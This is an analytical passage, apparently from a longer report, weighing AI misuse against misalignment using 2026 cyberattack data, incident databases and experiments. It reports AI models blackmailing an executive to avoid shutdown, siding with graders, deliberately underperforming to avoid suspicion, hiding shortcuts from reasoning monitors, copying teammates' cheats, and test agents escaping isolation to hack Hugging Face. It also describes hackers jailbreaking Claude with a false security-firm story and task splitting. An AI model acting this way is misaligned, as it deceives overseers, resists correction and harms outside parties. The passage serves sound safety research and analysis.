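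Films can change how people think about machines, at least for a while. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than those who watched a different film. Some people also seem to rely on images from fiction when they think about AI. In a British survey published in 2019 by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots.

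The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

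Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used it as shorthand, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked to describe a bad future. Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those had mentioned it themselves. One student had never seen *The Terminator* and still felt influenced by it. Participants found good futures harder to describe, and often described only robots doing the housework.

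Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. Most believed that it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they generally put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. This timeline may affect the ranking more than disbelief does, because someone who expects machines to become dangerous in a century or more has reason to worry first about criminals misusing AI. A few students had grown more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

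Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. That fits what the students said, but the interviews couldn't test it because there was no comparison group of people who had never come across these stories. Without the stories, the students might have taken the danger more seriously, or might not have thought of it at all. The students also had no technical training and came from a single city.

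No published experiment appears to have shown that fiction causes people to dismiss AI risks. In Young and Carpenter's study, the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, which, if anything, suggests the opposite. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same account of an AI agent that ignored its instructions, add a comparison to *The Terminator* for a random half, and ask how likely a more serious case is. They could repeat this with an account of a terrorist using AI and a comparison to a Bond villain. If the film comparison lowered people's estimates only for the agent, this would show that science fiction puts misalignment at a disadvantage in the ranking.

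### Stories in the training data

Science fiction may also affect the AI systems themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). The pretraining text includes many stories about AI turning on people, along with a lot of serious writing about why it might. The researcher Alex Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that learning to predict such text may make a model more likely to adopt bad goals.

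Anthropic now blames this kind of text for one of its best-known failures, a 2025 test in which its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company also said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. News coverage was blunter, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The economics blog Marginal Revolution responded by praising the benefits of "a positive world view".

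The technical report behind the claim, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situations where it occurred, and they favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. On this account, when the model acted as an agent with access to email, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

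In a test of whether Claude would sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had some other name, as if it were playing a different character. Training models on invented documents and stories about AI behaving well also cut their blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the problem. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations for the same results ("hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about). The model may have copied human blackmailers, such as resentful employees in novels, in a scenario that made blackmail an obvious option. Or its training on difficult tasks may have given it a slight tendency to seek power. Enough good stories could have outweighed either influence. Kutasov and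 colleagues also got the rate close to zero with a small set of chats in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, so an effective remedy doesn't have to involve fiction.

The best test so far is a controlled experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI should do, and the model chose between a good and a bad answer. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The first column of results covers questions about situations that also appeared in the added documents, and the second covers questions about other material.

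| Text about AI in training | Bad answers, matching situations | Bad answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped, so ordinary writing on the subject seems to make models choose worse answers. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from fiction. Adding documents about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the other questions. A model choosing at random between two answers would pick the bad one half the time, so a score of 45% or 51% looks more like no firm preference than a preference for harm.

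After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about good AI still behaved best, but the one trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the documents about bad AI only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted through post-training. Their models were far smaller than leading systems and only answered questions, so nobody knows how large these effects would be in an agent doing real work.

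AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training affects a model's behavior much more than stories about AI do. The group had a stake in the question, because critics had told it to stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI. The paper points out that Claude generally behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and nothing like the Terminator. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model read fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks. The model then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

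Post-training doesn't always work well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chats but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. The paper also reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is concerned that the problem could become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because writing about superhuman AI is especially negative.

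If stories do shape models, a failure's resemblance to a film is a poor reason to dismiss it, since some failures would resemble films because the model had learned from them. The influence of stories would also be a reason to interpret tests cautiously, because a model that blackmails someone in a scenario that reads like a thriller might not do so in an ordinary office. A model that learned blackmail from novels would still be a case of misalignment rather than misuse, because neither the novelists nor the company that trained it intended that behavior.

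## Weighing the record of harm done by people using AI

Someone can rank misuse first without taking a view on whether machines could have goals of their own, because people are already using AI to rob and spy on others. In autumn 2026, several governments warned that such attacks were increasing.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) quotes the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, at length in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use programs that direct an AI model through a break-in step by step. Their designers meant these programs for authorised tests of an organisation's defences, but criminals run them on cheap models that anyone can download, or on commercial models using access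 bought from illegal resellers. The best-known program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes "largely automated" attacks since at least October on organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order required it to, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests. Skinner also reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

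Japan has published a count, which is more precise than "marked" or "numerous". Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The reports of unauthorised access below come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access* (2026), and the daily rates are calculated from them.

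| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

At the spring rate, the Commission would have received about 90 reports in those 16 days of October, so roughly 740 were above that rate. It had received 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

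It is harder to say how many of the 740 were due to AI. The Commission's table doesn't mention AI, but Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers used AI to study their targets and break in. ScanNetSecurity's *Similar cyberattacks may continue* (2026) reports that the attackers searched web systems exhaustively for a way in, then found and copied personal data fairly quickly. That fits an AI agent, but older automated tools are also fast and thorough.

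The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks. The Commission warns that a company and its contractor may both report the same event, and Nippon.com points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. A single breach at a provider with several hundred customers could explain much of the October jump. The government also issued public warnings between 6 and 9 October, which may have led companies to look for break-ins and find older ones. But the table leaves out reports that go through other ministries, such as those from banks and telephone companies. The figures are good evidence that something got much worse in October, but we can infer little from them about how much AI contributed.

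Investigators elsewhere have a similar difficulty. The FBI's list of signs includes rapid bursts of traffic, quick changes to failed requests, and sometimes the word "artex" in the traffic. Attackers can easily remove that word, so the cases investigators identify most confidently may be those with the most careless attackers.

### Faster attacks and new ones

The NCSC judged that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not giving attackers new abilities. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the AI agents used hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agency thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

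This counts against the idea that AI has turned ordinary criminals into master hackers, but AI can still lead to much more harm by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attempt to break in through a common weakness succeeds 1% of the time and a success earns the thief £2,000, so each attempt earns £20 on average. If an attempt takes £50 worth of a skilled person's time, it loses money. If an AI agent can do the same work for £1, every company with that weakness becomes a profitable target, even though the method is the same. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly says that attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

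The NCSC had predicted this in an earlier assessment, forecasting that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Its newer forecasts therefore deserve some weight. In a November news release, *Cyber chief*, it warned that AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure could come within two years. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on how progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. The agency based its "faster, not new" judgement on attacks it had seen that autumn, and that judgement may not hold for attacks that use the newest models.

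### A spying campaign with a commercial model

In most of these cases, outsiders have to infer what the AI did, but the company that runs a model can check its own records. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of these organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

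Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers falsely told it that it was working for a security firm testing defences, and they split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. This is misuse in the strict sense, because the hackers wanted the harm and Claude had been told the work was legitimate.

The accountants' institute ICAEW notes that when the hackers used Claude, it sometimes invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as a secret it had extracted. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which limited how much work they could leave to it. Anthropic also published few technical details that outsiders could use to confirm its account. But Anthropic had access to the conversations, and companies don't usually gain by announcing that spies found their product useful.

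### The argument from existing motives

The general argument for ranking misuse first is that it requires only a capable AI system that obeys or can be tricked and a person who wants to do harm, and both exist. Misalignment can cause a disaster only if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended, but misuse can happen even if they succeed completely. A system that obeys its developers' customers would also obey someone who stole it.

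Many people already want to do harm. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. These governments had reasons to attack Britain before they had AI agents. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

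A motive has rarely been enough for mass killing, though. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax bacteria it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, two years before its nerve gas attack, harmed nobody. The argument extends to biological weapons only if AI gives people like the cult's members the skill they lacked.

### Trials of help with biological work

Two controlled trials published in 2026 tested how much AI helps novices with biology. One, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. A random half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%), so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices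 finish them.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al.) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two results are compatible, because a person can learn to explain an operation without being able to perform it. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both trials, so repeating the experiments might now show that AI helps more in the laboratory.

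The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated weapons and cyberattacks as a single risk, but the evidence for the two is very different. Hackers have used AI in real attacks, while the evidence that AI helps novices with biology comes mainly from computer-based tests.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases cover more kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news articles, of events in which AI allegedly did harm or nearly did. An automated classifier then sorts the events by cause, intent and type of harm, using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. These are the figures for the 988 events it had sorted by July 2026:

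| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: human | 281 | 28% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |

The "AI" category in the first row includes any harm that arises from what a system did, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice by mistake. So although the row seems to contradict the popular ranking, it doesn't mean that 71% of incidents involved misalignment. At least 127 incidents must count as both AI-caused and intentional, because 416 were intentional and only 289 had a human or other cause. That probably doesn't mean an AI system was scheming in all 127. If a swindler uses a fake video, a classifier could reasonably name AI as the cause, since AI made the video, and still call the harm intentional.

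The narrower categories allow a better comparison. Of the 261 system failures, 253 involved an AI that wasn't capable or reliable enough. That leaves at most eight in which an AI system pursued its own goals against people's wishes. Cases of malicious use therefore outnumber cases of misalignment by at least 35 to 1, the largest ratio in favour of ranking misuse first.

The same subtraction shows why that ratio deserves little trust. Of the 283 malicious incidents, 193 were fraud or targeted manipulation and 84 were disinformation or surveillance, which leaves only six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined. Six is far too low a count for AI-assisted hacking. *RiskNet* (2026), a separate collection built from news stories, puts 18% of its incidents in that category. If the database misses so many cyberattacks, its count of eight possible misalignment cases may be just as incomplete.

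More recent figures support the popular ranking somewhat better. By November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository classed about half of all reported incidents as intentional, and malicious use was still the largest category. The difference from 42% probably comes from newer events. The database already held 1,366 incidents in March, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so the table leaves out at least 378. About seven in ten of those would have to be intentional to bring the overall share up to half. That would fit the longer trend in the repository's data, where the intentional and human-caused shares both rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

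### Who reports and what goes unseen

Members of the public and experts send in reports voluntarily, so the database mostly contains events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. About half involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video of a politician is easy to notice and makes a good news story, and a fraud victim usually finds out that the money has gone. A company whose AI agent faked a test result may never find out, and has little reason to tell anyone if it does.

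*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that AI developers and users report too few incidents. Compilers may also not record the details that matter for misalignment. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the main general databases don't require a description of how an AI agent failed. Definitions also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions of an incident include harm that could have happened but didn't, while others exclude it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, follows the EU AI Act's wide definition of misuse, which includes well-meaning mistakes.

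Much misuse also goes unseen, since competent spies hide their work and governments rarely announce whom they are watching. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats the databases' counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. But the share of cases that get reported could differ greatly between misuse and misalignment. Nobody knows the real rates, but if the database contained, say, one in 100 cases of malicious use and one in 10,000 cases of misalignment, the true totals would be 28,300 and up to 80,000, and the order could be reversed. According to TIME, Simon Mylius, who developed the classifier, is working on a way to interpret the reports with methods from disease surveillance, which faces the same problem because only some sick people go to a clinic.

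### Frequent harm and rare disasters

Even in a complete count, a faked homework essay and a nationwide power cut would each be one incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that would also count as just one incident.

In the Japanese figures, none of the 726 reports from April to July 2026 was known to involve more than 10 million people, but six reports from August to mid-October were. Those six made up only 0.3% of all reports since April, but they accounted for at least 60 million of the roughly 260 million personal records that leaked. Judging the danger in July from the previous four months would have been misleading, because those months included none of the largest leaks.

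A few years without a disaster can rule out only a high rate of such disasters. If a kind of disaster happens on average r times a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and AI has not caused a catastrophe that killed a million people. At the usual 95% level of confidence, this rules out only rates above 3/4 a year, or one every 16 months. The record is consistent with both a risk of one in ten a year and a risk of one in ten thousand. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although AI systems have become far more capable during those four years.

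This limit applies equally to an engineered plague and to a system that escapes human control, so the record provides almost no evidence about which is more likely to kill millions of people.

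## Weighing the evidence that AI systems act against their instructions

Incident databases contain few cases of AI systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them, so most of what researchers know about misalignment comes from experiments and from one large incident in July 2026. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time to find out what causes a behaviour, but the experimental setup may itself have produced that behaviour. Behaviour outside an experiment is certainly real, but its causes are much harder to separate.

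### Blackmail in an invented company

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the study that found the blackmail Anthropic now attributes to stories about evil AI. Each model handled email for an invented business and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive would shut it down and replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

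The researchers ran this scene 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scene, and it made the threat in 9% of runs of a version adapted for it.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept the threat and explicitly told the model not to use people's private affairs as leverage, blackmail became less common, but some models still did it.

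Critics called the scenario contrived, and Lynch and colleagues partly agreed. They had left the model almost no choice except blackmail or failure, and had put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which made blackmail an obvious move. They also knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such research to the studies of the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. In their view, both relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human motives to their subjects.

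The best defense of the blackmail tests is that a contrived test can still be informative, as a crash test is. Engineers drive a car into a wall to find out what happens to the passengers, even though most drivers avoid walls. The blackmail tests likewise refute the claim that a model with a harmless goal and ordinary safety training would never act against its employer. But the 96% blackmail rate doesn't show how often an AI agent in a real office would blackmail someone, just as a crash test doesn't show how often cars crash. The true rate could be one in a million, or zero.

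Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether its situation was real before acting. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. If recognising a test improves behaviour, contrived scenarios could understate the danger. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and something else could have influenced both its conclusion and its behaviour.

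Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, since Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate sharply by changing a model's training data. But the scenario has been public since June 2025, and newer models may recognise it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often, which lends this worry some support. The newer models' perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the earlier 96% failure rate was of a problem.

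### Models that side with their grader

Lynch and colleagues showed what finished models would do under pressure, but not how training could make a model work against the people it serves. One possibility is that the model learns to seek high scores from whatever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

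The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders prefer finishing the task at all costs. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

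| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, it broke promises 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier version. A developer who happened to use such a grader could have wrongly concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

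Training seems to have increased the model's attention to graders in particular, rather than its readiness to absorb any new information. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed preference generally influenced the model more as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was instead between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, the effect changed comparatively little.

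These were unfinished versions of o3, and the safety training that OpenAI gives its products might have removed the tendency or only hidden it. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. A good result on this test would be hard to interpret, because a capable model can recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

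Some models attend to their graders in this way even without invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Shortcuts that models stop mentioning

That example is known only because the model wrote down its reasoning. Developers rely heavily on such written reasoning to catch cheating, and a mistake at Google showed how easily training can spoil it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,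 2026) quotes the main passage.

By the end of the run, terms related to cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

These percentages are shares of the shortcuts the model took, not of all its tasks. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects a similar rise in cheating, it would have taken 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts that the model mentioned at all would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

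In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty was why it stopped doing so in the other run. The model need not have planned to hide anything, since a penalty on certain words makes those words rarer. This was one small run that did not contribute to any Google product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It is still good evidence that a model whose reasoning mentions cheating less does not necessarily cheat less.

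### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see one another's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at the test itself. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

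Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. These were live teams, so agents weren't randomly assigned to see one, and accepted cheats would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

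| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. The first row shows 44%, compared with 7% for agents working alone. Most of the difference seems to come from one sentence telling agents in teams that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

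The agents had a rule against cheating but worked in a system that openly accepted cheats, and a human newcomer might also conclude that the rule didn't count. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that past records suggested the approach was acceptable. That would mean they misjudged what people wanted rather than defied it. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Those agents had little reason to think cheating was allowed, though they had learned a method that worked.

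A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was in the record but not marked as accepted, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

The effect on later behaviour was weaker. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The effect seems to have lasted about as long as the conversation, which makes sense because the experiments never retrained the models.

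Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so not every capable model copies a teammate's cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be rash to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. The results show how one cheat can lead to others, but not how often real teams of agents would produce the first one.

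### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its unreleased models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company.

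METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were doing. METR evaluates AI models and takes no payment for work of this kind. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

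They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some became coordinators who assigned work and recruited others. A few agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and tried to get a passing score anyway. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the codes they already had.

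METR had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Helping other agents was a reason for 21, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent.

The attack had real but limited consequences. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into one other service and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and nobody was hurt.

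People were slow to notice what the agents were doing. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. The company repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

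METR's account has some weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details, although METR reports that nothing else important was removed without disclosure. The broad facts are fairly secure because OpenAI and Hugging Face also published accounts, but the counts of the agents' motives are much less reliable, since the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

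### Misalignment, careless testing or both

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. There is good evidence that the test's design mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there (93/198 compared with 7/700).

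OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have, to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that its products use, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than 100-fold in early experiments.

People made mistakes. They set impossible tasks without meaning to, gave agents a shared system they could use to communicate, and carried on after two alarms. This was not misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, whereas the people behind that autumn's AI-assisted break-ins intended them.

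The errors explain why the agents were stuck and how they got out, but not why they attacked another company instead of giving up. The agents understood their orders. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice target, and another reasoned that the attack was outside its task but concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already classed reward hacking as misalignment because the systems knew that users didn't want the cheating and did it anyway.

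An agent that cheats on an impossible task is still responsible for cheating, even if the person who set the task was careless. Impossible tasks also don't force agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 was given one in every run of Vaid's experiments and reported it, though Vaid's instructions told agents how to give up.

Training contributed to this behavior in the OpenAI models. OpenAI reviewed the runs that had produced the main model and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This case involved both developer error and misalignment, because the developers mistakenly rewarded the cheating and misalignment resulted.

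Calling the case an outlier is harder to justify. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped from closed test systems to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The July case was exceptional for the number of agents and the damage outside the company. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work, where files go missing and passwords expire. The fall by a factor of 100 is more reassuring, but it means that good instructions suppress a tendency the model still has.

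Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot". It deserves that name as a warning about control, because hundreds of agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them, against a company that had nothing to do with the test, and none told a human. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human.

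This is weaker evidence for the larger fear that AI systems will try to take power from people. The agents were trying to pass a test. Many tried to fool the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive humans. A few agents showed ethical concerns. One refused to join because it recognised the attack as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. But such concerns seldom changed what agents did, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

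### Evidence that current models are safe enough

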